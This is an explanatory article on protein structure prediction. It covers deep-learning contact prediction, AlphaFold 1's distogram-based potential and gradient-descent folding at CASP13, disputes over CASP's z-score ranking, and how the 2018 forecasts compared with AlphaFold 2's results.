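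The laboratory had not entered the contact category, but it later shared its predictions with the assessors. Of the top L/5 contacts, 77% were correct for T0806 and 64% for T0824, the target of its other outstanding model. T0806 was the only free-modelling domain of the round for which one of the assessors' two searches found more than 500 related sequences. The T0806 model therefore shows how useful predicted contacts can be when the alignment is deep, but it is weak evidence about typical free-modelling targets in 2014.

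### Treating the contact map as an image

For a protein of L residues, the contact map is an L × L grid with a 1 wherever two residues touch and a 0 everywhere else. Wang and colleagues treated the map as an image in which each pair of residues is a pixel, and trained a neural network to label every pixel as contact or non-contact.

Contacts form patterns in such an image. If two strands of a beta sheet run in opposite directions and residue 20 touches residue 60, then 21 probably touches 59 and 22 probably touches 58, which makes a diagonal line. A coevolution program scores each pair by its own coupling, so it misses the contact between 21 and 59 if their signal is weak. A network that has learned the pattern can still predict that contact. It can also discount a strong signal that is isolated and fits no known pattern.

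Wang and colleagues' network has two parts. The first processes features of individual residues, such as which amino acids occur at each position and whether the residue is likely to be in a helix or a strand. The program combines the first part's output for every pair of residues into a grid and includes the coevolution scores. The second part processes the grid layer by layer, recalculating each pair's values from those of neighbouring pairs. With filters three cells wide, for example, each layer extends the area that influences a pair's values by one residue in every direction, so 60 layers extend it by 60.

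Networks with that many layers used to be hard to train. A residual network makes it easier by having each block compute a correction F(x) and add it to the block's input x:

output = x + F(x)

A block that doesn't improve the prediction can leave its input x almost unchanged, so extra layers do less harm. Pearce and Zhang count about 60 hidden layers in Wang and colleagues' program.

Deep learning alone had not been enough to predict contacts accurately. Hou and colleagues say that a deep network was the best contact predictor at CASP10, but the best precision in that round was 20%. Pearce and Zhang say such early networks were weak partly because they predicted each contact from a small window of surrounding residues.

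The network scored 77% on the CASP11 proteins, whose structures were already known. Its developers also tested it blind in September and October 2016 by entering it in CAMEO, an automated test that sends out new sequences every week. On 41 hard targets, its precision was 75%, compared with 54% for MetaPSICOV and 34% for CCMpred. Some of these targets may have had distant templates, so the 75% isn't directly comparable with the 47% at CASP12.

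By CASP13 several groups had similar deep networks. Shrestha, Fajardo and colleagues (2019) report in *Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13* that the previous round's winner, with its 47%, would have finished outside the top third. Larger databases are unlikely to explain most of this gain. *Analysis of several key factors influencing deep learning-based inter-residue contact prediction* tested CCMpred on 108 CASP13 domains, using the alignments built for the deep-learning program MULTICOM-NOVEL. For contacts between residues 12 to 23 positions apart, CCMpred reached 38% precision and MULTICOM-NOVEL 64%.

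### Shallow alignments and the contacts still missing

The networks reduced the need for deep alignments but did not remove it. One CAMEO target of 217 residues had only about 65 effective sequences, or 0.3 per residue. Wang and colleagues' network got 77% of the top L/5 contacts right, compared with 5% for CCMpred, and the resulting model had the correct fold. This was an unusually good result. In their wider tests, 219 of the 579 proteins had 500 or fewer effective sequences, and models built from the network's contacts had a TM-score above 0.5 for only 72 of those 219.

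Kryshtafovych and colleagues reported that at CASP13, every free-modelling target with a depth above 1 had at least one model with a GDT_TS over 50, as did most targets with a depth above 0.1. Part of that success came from predicting distances as well as contacts. DNA sequenced in bulk from soil, water and other environments supplied additional related sequences. This raised the depth of two free-modelling targets from below 1 to above 2, but the overall effect was modest.

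A precision of 70% also covers only a short list of the safest predictions. Shrestha and colleagues point out that, for the top L contacts, the F-score was only about 24%. The F-score combines precision with recall, the percentage of real contacts that the program finds:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a protein of 100 residues has 150 long-range contacts, and 30 of a program's 100 predictions are right. Precision is 30%, recall is 20% and F is 24%. If 14 of the 30 are among the top 20 predictions, precision on the usual measure is still 70%. The F-score is harsh here, because even a perfect list of 100 contacts would score only 80%, but it does show that most of the contact map was still missing or wrong in 2018.

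Modellers can tolerate some wrong contacts if no single one has too much influence. At CASP13, Hou and colleagues used Rosetta with no penalty when a predicted pair of residues was 3.5 to 8 Å apart. Beyond 8 Å, the penalty grew at first with the square of the excess distance but soon only linearly, which limited the pull of a false contact. They also found that building a structure directly from the contacts worked better for large, complicated folds than adding contacts to fragment assembly.

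### Family history or physics?

Couteiral, who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, argues that the programs built on coevolution have largely learned "protein genealogy" rather than physics. The evidence comes from programs newer than CASP13. In one test, researchers altered a protein's binding pocket so that it should no longer hold ATP, its usual partner molecule, but four programs still placed ATP there.

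Most of the opposing evidence also comes from later programs. Couteiral cites work by Roney and Ovchinnikov indicating that AlphaFold 2 has learned something about the energy of protein structures. AlphaFold 2 also does well on artificial proteins, which have no evolutionary history. Couteiral replies that their designers choose simple, well-behaved folds, so the program has little searching to do.

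The description fits the purely statistical methods, since their couplings come from one family's sequences and include no physical forces. The networks learned from thousands of known structures, and some of what they learned carried over to unfamiliar proteins. Wang and colleagues trained their network mostly on soluble proteins and tested it on 398 membrane proteins. Models built from its predicted contacts had a TM-score above 0.5 for 208 of them, compared with 10 for models built from templates in the training set. The network had therefore learned more than whole folds, but recurring patterns of helices and strands would be enough to explain the result, even if it had learned nothing about physical forces.

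## AlphaFold 1 at CASP13 and the forecasts drawn from it

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018, under the group name A7D, with the first version of AlphaFold. Like the best contact predictors of that round, AlphaFold used a deep residual network to analyze coevolution in an alignment, but it predicted distances instead of contacts. A contact map records residue pairs 9 Å and 18 Å apart identically, as not in contact. Predicted distances distinguish these pairs, so residues that do not touch also help determine the shape of the chain.

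### From an alignment to a distogram

*Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes the final form of AlphaFold 1. The system collects related sequences and fits a Potts model to them, much like CCMpred's. For each pair of positions, its neural network receives both the usual single score and the 484 model parameters used to calculate it, so it can use information on which amino acids occur together. Its other inputs include the frequency of each amino acid at each position and the places where related sequences have gaps.

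The network has 220 residual blocks. Each block's filter is three cells wide, and the spacing between those cells cycles through 1, 2, 4 and 8 residues from one block to the next. Four blocks therefore extend the area that influences a pair by 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 residues in every direction, whereas four blocks with ordinary filters would extend it by four.

DeepMind trained the network on 29,427 domains of known structure and kept 1,820 for testing. It put all domains from the same superfamily, a group of proteins with a common ancestor, in the same set, so the network could not do well in the tests by memorising related proteins. The network trained on pieces of the grid covering 64 by 64 residues, cut at random positions, which turned each protein into thousands of different examples. DeepMind also computed the inputs from random halves of each alignment, so that the network also trained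 on alignments with fewer sequences.

For every pair of residues, the network divides the range from 2 to 22 Å into 64 equal bins, each about 0.31 Å wide, and gives a probability for each bin. The full set of probabilities is the distogram. Probability spread over many bins indicates an uncertain distance, and Senior and colleagues found that narrower distributions were more accurate.

### From a distogram to a structure

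AlphaFold turns these probabilities into a potential, a score that is lower for structures that agree better with the predictions:

V = −Σ log[ P(dᵢⱼ | sequence, MSA) / P(dᵢⱼ | length) ] + torsion term + clash term

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the beta-carbons of residues i and j in the structure under test, and the sum covers all pairs. The probability in the numerator comes from the distogram. The reference probability in the denominator comes from a smaller network that is given the protein's length and the two residues' positions in the chain, but not the sequence. Dividing by the reference corrects for distances that are common in any protein. If the distogram gives a distance a probability of 0.4 and the reference gives it 0.05, the pair adds −log(8), or about −2.1. A distance with a distogram probability of 0.01 and the same reference adds about +1.6.

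The torsion term favours the backbone angles that the network considers likely, and the clash term, borrowed from Rosetta, penalises overlapping atoms. The program fits a smooth curve through the bins, so that the potential has a slope at every distance up to 18 Å. It can then search for a structure by gradient descent:

1. It draws starting values for the two main backbone angles of each residue from the network's predictions.
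2. It computes the position of every beta-carbon, the distances between them and the potential.
3. It works out how a small change in each angle would affect the potential, and adjusts all the angles together to lower it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, typically for several hundred steps, until the potential stops falling.
5. It keeps the 20 best structures found so far. It starts 90% of later runs from one of these, with random noise added to the angles, and the rest from fresh values.

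Unlike fragment assembly, which makes random local changes, gradient descent calculates how to adjust the whole chain to lower the potential. It can get stuck in a poor structure if the potential has many low points, but AlphaFold's was smooth enough that this mattered little. Restarting from earlier structures raised the average TM-score, which measures similarity to the true overall shape from 0 to 1, only from 0.636 to 0.641.

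DeepMind did not have its gradient descent method when CASP13 began. Evans, Jumper and colleagues explain in *De novo structure prediction with deep-learning based scoring*, the team's summary for the round, that the early submissions came from two versions of fragment assembly. From target T0975 onwards, gradient descent replaced one version and supplied model 1, while the other version stayed in use. AlphaFold's competition results therefore come from a mixture of methods.

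Senior and colleagues later ran gradient descent on the earlier targets too, and found that it did better on average than fragment assembly in every difficulty category. Their companion paper, *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, makes a weaker claim, that gradient descent was on a par with traditional search and needed less computation. In either case, the change of search method can't explain most of AlphaFold's lead.

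Repeated runs of gradient descent gave similar structures even when those structures were incorrect, while fragment assembly gave more varied ones. This lack of variety was a weakness in a contest with five models per target. In their CASP13 talk, *De novo protein folding using statistical potentials from deep learning*, Evans, Jumper and colleagues listed this "false confidence" among the things that went wrong.

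### Two competing methods

The closest comparisons to AlphaFold 1 are the methods of Jinbo Xu's and Yang Zhang's groups. Xu's group had built Wang and colleagues' contact network. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who also competed at CASP13, compared the three approaches in a widely read blog post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), and published a revised version as a journal letter, *AlphaFold at CASP13* (2019).

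| Group | Prediction passed to the folding step | Folding method | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Contacts | I-TASSER, an elaborate modelling program | Yes |
| Xu | Upper and lower limits on distances | CNS, a program that looks for structures within given limits | No |
| AlphaFold | Full probability distributions over distance | Gradient descent | No |

Xu's network also predicted a probability for each range of distances. According to the letter, which corrects the blog post on this point, his program then used only the mean and variance of each distribution to set the limits. This loses information when a distribution has two peaks. If 6 Å and 14 Å are equally likely and everything between them is unlikely, the mean is 10 Å, which is almost certainly wrong. AlphaFold's potential would have dips at both distances, and the predictions for other pairs could determine which one fits.

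AlQuraishi thought that Xu's distance predictions and Zhang's stronger folding program might have rivalled AlphaFold if the two groups had worked together. CASP's results give this some support. RaptorX-Contact, an entry from Xu's laboratory, was one of the two best contact predictors of the round but ranked only 34th for three-dimensional structure over all domains. Xu's method did not use templates, which must account for part of that gap, since some targets had them.

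### The ranking and an objection to it

Senior and colleagues report results for 43 hard domains, 31 of them free modelling and 12 borderline. AlphaFold's models reached a TM-score of at least 0.7 on 24 domains, compared with 14 for the next best group. AlphaFold looks less impressive by GDT_TS, reaching 70 or more on only 11 of the 43.

CASP ranks groups by z-scores, which compare each model with other groups' models of the same domain:

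z = (model's score − average score) / standard deviation

If the models of a domain average 40 with a standard deviation of 10, a model that scores 65 has a z-score of 2.5. According to CASP's *TS Analysis*, the organisers then drop models with a z-score below −2, recalculate the average and standard deviation without them, and raise every z-score below a floor of either −2 or 0 to that floor. A group's total is the sum of its z-scores over all domains. For hard domains, the assessors combined z-scores for GDT_TS with those for QCS, which measures how well a model arranges its helices and strands.

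A commenter on CASP's online forum congratulated DeepMind but argued that this system favours unusual methods. When many groups build good models from the same template, the average is high and each group gets few points, whereas a new method that succeeds where the others fail gets many. The commenter instead averaged plain GDT scores over 112 domains, which put the Zhang group first with 71.72, MULTICOM second with 70.98 and AlphaFold third with 70.53.

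| Measure | Domains | AlphaFold | Zhang group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed z-scores, assessors' formula | 31 free modelling | 52.8 | 36.6 |
| Summed z-scores, assessors' formula | 43 free modelling and borderline | 68.3 | 48.2 |
| Summed z-scores, GDT_TS only, floor of 0 | All 104 | 128.1 | 108.2 |
| Average GDT | 112 in the forum post | 70.53 | 71.72 |

Ranking by average score and ranking by summed z-scores can produce different winners. For example, on a hard domain where models average 35 with a standard deviation of 10, group A might score 60 and group B 45. On a domain with a template, where models average 75 with the same standard deviation, A might score 65 and B 82. B has the higher average score, 63.5 against 62.5. With a floor of 0, however, A's z-scores add up to 2.5 and B's to 1.7, because A's −1 on the second domain counts as 0. With a floor of −2, the −1 counts in full, so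 A's total falls to 1.5 and B wins.

The floor had some effect of this kind at CASP13. Raising it from −2 to 0 over all 104 domains added 7.6 to AlphaFold's total but only 0.6 to the Zhang group's, because AlphaFold had lost more points on domains where it scored below average. AlphaFold came first with either floor.

AlphaFold also used no templates, except in two cases where the team consulted them to divide a protein into domains. Of the 104 domains, 61 were template-based, so an average over all of them partly measures the advantage of having a template. On those 61, AlphaFold still ranked fourth by first models and first by the best of each group's five models. For T0957s1-D2, a harder template-based target, its first model had a GDT_TS of 88.0, 12 points above any other group's first model.

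On hard domains, Abriata and Dal Peraro found the same groups at the top when they used GDT_TS alone. That supports the assessors' formula, but their check still relied on z-scores, so it does not answer the forum objection by itself. The count of 24 domains against 14 does answer it, because the count uses a fixed threshold and does not depend on how other groups performed. AlphaFold's lead on hard targets was therefore real, but most CASP targets had templates, and on an average target it was roughly level with the best existing methods.

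### Which parts of the system mattered

Senior and colleagues tested their potential on 377 domains, each from a different superfamily and none from a superfamily in the training set. The full system had an average TM-score of about 0.64. Without the distance term it scored 0.266, well below the 0.5 that usually indicates the right fold, so the torsion and clash terms are not enough to fold a protein. Removing either of those terms while keeping the distance term lowered the score only slightly.

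The 64 narrow bins were not essential either. The team merged neighbouring bins and found that accuracy began to fall only when fewer than six remained in the range the potential used. With six bins, each was about 2.5 Å wide. AlphaFold therefore needed only approximate distances between residues, including many pairs that were not in contact.

Accounts differ on how much the reference correction mattered. In his 2018 post, AlQuraishi wrote that it "evidently had a large impact" and that this had surprised him. DeepMind's slides at the meeting included the line "Reference state correction matters". In the 2020 tests, however, removing the correction reduced accuracy only slightly. The test result deserves more weight because the post and slides include no measurement of the effect. The correction may have mattered more in the earlier versions with fragment assembly, which DeepMind was still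 using during the first part of CASP13. It should also matter less for confident predictions, because the distogram's probabilities then vary far more from bin to bin than the reference does.

AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from its ideas, such as using whole distributions, and half from the engineering of the network. The published tests can't show whether he was right, because they varied how the potential used one set of predictions and did not compare AlphaFold's network with a smaller one or with Xu's. Their results also don't apply exactly to CASP13, where accuracy was lower than on the 377 test domains.

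### How much the whole field improved

AlphaFold had the best model for only about a third of the targets, although its lead was larger on the harder ones. Lupas and colleagues call its performance "more incremental than transformational". Several groups shared much of the progress in 2018. GDT_TS for the hardest targets rose from about 40 in 2016 to above 60 on the organisers' chart of the best model from any group. Kryshtafovych and colleagues saw a similar though smaller rise when they averaged the six best groups on each target, so one group can't have produced it alone.

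Abriata, Tamo and Dal Peraro (2019) report in *A further leap of improvement in tertiary structure prediction in CASP13* that every hard domain had at least one model with roughly the right overall shape, which they think had probably never happened before. For T1001-D1, a free-modelling domain of 139 residues, the assessors put 106 models in the best cluster, and the one they singled out had a GDT_TS of 74. The domain's alignment was very shallow, with 0.04 effective sequences per residue.

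Other groups also succeeded on some targets where AlphaFold did not. T0998 had too few known relatives for coevolution to help much, and according to AlQuraishi's letter, AlphaFold did poorly on it. The assessors credited ZHOU-SPOT alone with the best model of that domain, well ahead of the runners-up.

To judge the size of AlphaFold's advance, AlQuraishi took the average gain in mean free-modelling GDT_TS per round between CASP10 and CASP12 and extrapolated it to CASP13. By this measure AlphaFold, the best group, advanced by about 1.8 times the usual amount, or "roughly two CASPs in one". His letter rounds the 1.8 to "roughly twice". The second-best group advanced by almost exactly the usual amount.

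AlQuraishi advised readers to take the comparison with a "mountainful of salt", because it depended on a few recent rounds and because the difficulty of the targets varies. The average rests on only two gains, a small one in 2014 and a large one in 2016. If those gains were 2 and 18 points, for example, the average would be 10, and a gain of 18 points in 2018 would be 1.8 times the average but no larger than the 2016 gain. He noted that the 2016 advance was about equal in absolute size to the 2018 one, and that it attracted few headlines. If the baseline had included the ten flat years before CASP10, the 2018 gain would have been far more than 1.8 times the average.

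### The 2018 forecast and the result in 2020

In December 2018, AlQuraishi also wrote that if progress continued at the new, faster rate, mean GDT_TS on free-modelling targets might reach about 85 in two more rounds, or four years. He regarded this as a solution for the overall shape of proteins, though not for fine detail, where scores on the stricter GDT_HA were much lower. He saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new conceptual breakthroughs. He also thought some people had left the meeting too optimistic, since DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

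The 2019 letter changed the forecast to about five years. It expressed more confidence that exponential growth in the number of known sequences would bring some improvement without new methods. According to the letter, breakthroughs were needed mainly for predicting a structure from a single sequence, without using related sequences.

AlphaFold 2 reached roughly the predicted level in two years, half the time AlQuraishi had allowed. DeepMind's chart of the best team's median on free-modelling targets shows about 40 for the leading team in 2016 and about 60 for AlphaFold in 2018. The 2018 value is estimated from the height of a bar, and the nearest printed figure, in the companion paper, is a mean GDT_TS of 61.4 rather than a median. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 87.0 on free-modelling targets and 92.4 over all targets. The forecast was for a mean, which a few poor models can pull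 down, so the median of 87.0 is not an exact test of it.

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, written after the 2020 results, AlQuraishi recalled thinking in 2018 that most targets would not score above 90 until the late 2020s, though he acknowledged that he had not put this in the earlier post. He also recalled expecting a median error of about 4 Å by 2022, whereas AlphaFold 2 achieved 1.6 Å in 2020. These recollections are weaker evidence of what experts expected than the published forecast, because he wrote them down when he already knew the outcome. He also summarized that forecast more loosely, giving a median "between 70 and 90" at CASP15, in 2022, instead of a mean of about 85.
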